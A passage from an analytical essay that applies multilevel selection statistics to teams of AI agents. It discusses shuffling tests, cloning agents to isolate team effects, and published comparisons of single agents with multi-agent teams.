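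Some systems have no individual lineages to follow. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a supervising agent studies the record of one team and designs the next, changing the roles between teams. A team's fitness would have to be something like the number of later teams that inherit its design. That requires an MLS2 analysis, so Cov(W, Z) does not apply.

An investigator also has to decide which agents form a group. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) notes that agents that never solve a task together can still share experience as they improve. Grouping the same agents by shared experience or by teamwork would give different between-group terms.

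### Shuffling labels and moving agents

A common statistical check is to shuffle the team labels many times, keeping each agent's skill and number of copies fixed, and see whether the observed between-group term is unusually large. If we return to individual credit, with a hundred of each of the four agents, and pair every agent with another of equal skill, the between-group term is 2.125, which is all of the selection. Shuffling gives an average of about 1.06 with a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the observed value is far outside the range expected by chance. But an agent's number of copies still depends only on its own skill, so the test has detected sorting, meaning that similar agents ended up together.

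Replacing the between-group term with β2 does not help. With a hundred copies of the original teams A and B, β2 is still +0.4, while shuffling the labels gives values around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The result would look highly significant, even though the only thing that isn't random is who works with whom.

Shuffling can also miss a real team effect. If teamwork gave every agent one extra copy, none of the covariances would change.

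A more careful version exchanges labels only between agents of equal skill. In the example, only the two agents with skill 2 can exchange labels, and this changes nothing because both have four copies. The weakness is that agents with equal measured skill may still have different instructions, memories or tools.

Software allows a better test: putting identical copies of one agent into different teams and comparing how they do. Biologists can approximate this with plant cuttings, but a developer can duplicate an agent exactly, including its stored memory, and run the copies at the same time. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so each copy needs many runs. If the teams get the same tasks, any remaining difference is a team effect.

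If all teams help their members equally, moving an agent between teams will make no difference, but running a copy of it alone will reveal the benefit. The developer must then decide what counts as alone, for example whether the copy inherits its teammates' tools and their share of the computing budget.

The agent's history also matters. Hwang and colleagues let teams and single agents improve themselves over several rounds by rewriting their own instructions. On LoCoBench, a team of identical strong models reached a success rate of 87.2 per cent, compared with 74.4 per cent for the same model improving alone. By then the team's planner was doing everything itself, with an average of 1.00 agents active per session, so help from teammates during the task can't explain the gap. Hwang and colleagues attribute it to what the planner had learned in the team, including a workflow that the team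 had written into its rules.

This resembles Bourrat's woodlice, whose companions change the trait that fitness depends on. A copy of the planner that kept its instructions would probably do as well alone as in the team, and an investigator who tested only that copy would conclude that the team had contributed nothing. To measure the team's contribution to the skill itself, the investigator would also need to test a copy from before the improvement rounds. Chance may also account for some of the gap, since Hwang and colleagues ran the improvement process only once in each condition.

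### Do teams add anything to their members?

Controlled comparisons have found that teams of agents sometimes score much higher than single agents and sometimes much lower. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models on six benchmarks, each model alone and in four kinds of team, with the same tools and instructions and a matched limit on total steps. On financial analysis, teams with a central coordinator averaged 0.631, compared with 0.349 for single agents. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, the same kind of team scored 0.282, compared with 0.568 for single agents. The financial questions could be split into parts that agents researched in parallel. The planning tasks needed only a few steps in a fixed order, and team members spent effort looking up what they could all already see.

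In a preregistered study, Yang and Shi compared single agents with teams of three in about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations. One member of the team planned and talked to the customer, another operated the database, and a third advised on company policy. All three used the same model as the single agent. Over 12 combinations of model and type of service, the team's success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's (95 per cent confidence interval 12 to 44). Part of the loss may be due to the team's design, because the planner never saw the definitions of the database tools. Also, when the database agent was ordered to change records, it carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time.

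Other results are closer to zero. Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, found that letting several calls to a model debate, revise or compete improved average accuracy by at most 4.6 points, for roughly two to four times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Pappu and colleagues had four different models discuss each problem for four rounds and then vote:

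| Benchmark | Team | Best single member |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86 | 86.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 76 | 78 |
| SimpleQA | 51 | 52 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28 | 29 |
| MATH-500 | 63 | 73.5 |

With 100 problems per benchmark, only the last difference is large enough to take seriously. Pappu and colleagues emphasize larger shortfalls, of 6.3 to 41.1 per cent, but they measure these against an ideal team that always picks a correct answer if any member has one.

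Team effects are real for some tasks, so researchers can't dismiss every between-group term among AI agents as a by-product. But most of these studies measure the average effect of working in a team, while the between-group term depends on differences between teams. If every agent gained the same 28 points from teamwork on financial analysis, the between-group term would not change. To separate the by-product from the team effect, researchers need solo and team results for agents of different skill, as in the comparison of weak and strong models.

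Some tasks have a built-in group effect. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), language models play a game in which a group must reach a shared target to avoid a likely loss. One model's contribution improves everyone's chances, so a between-group term for contributions would not be just a by-product. Selecting models by their payoffs within a single group favours the one that contributes least. At a risk level of 0.9, groups of models selected this way reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent for groups of models chosen at random.

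A real team effect can also make the between-group term for skill negative. On LoCoBench, before any self-improvement, the strong model working alone succeeded in 73.1 per cent of tasks, and a team of its copies succeeded in 63.0 per cent. A team with one strong member and otherwise weak ones reached 80.5 per cent, because the weak members took over the reading and fewer sessions ran out of time. The mixed team scored higher than the all-strong team despite its lower average skill, so the between-group term would be negative in a population of just these two kinds of team.
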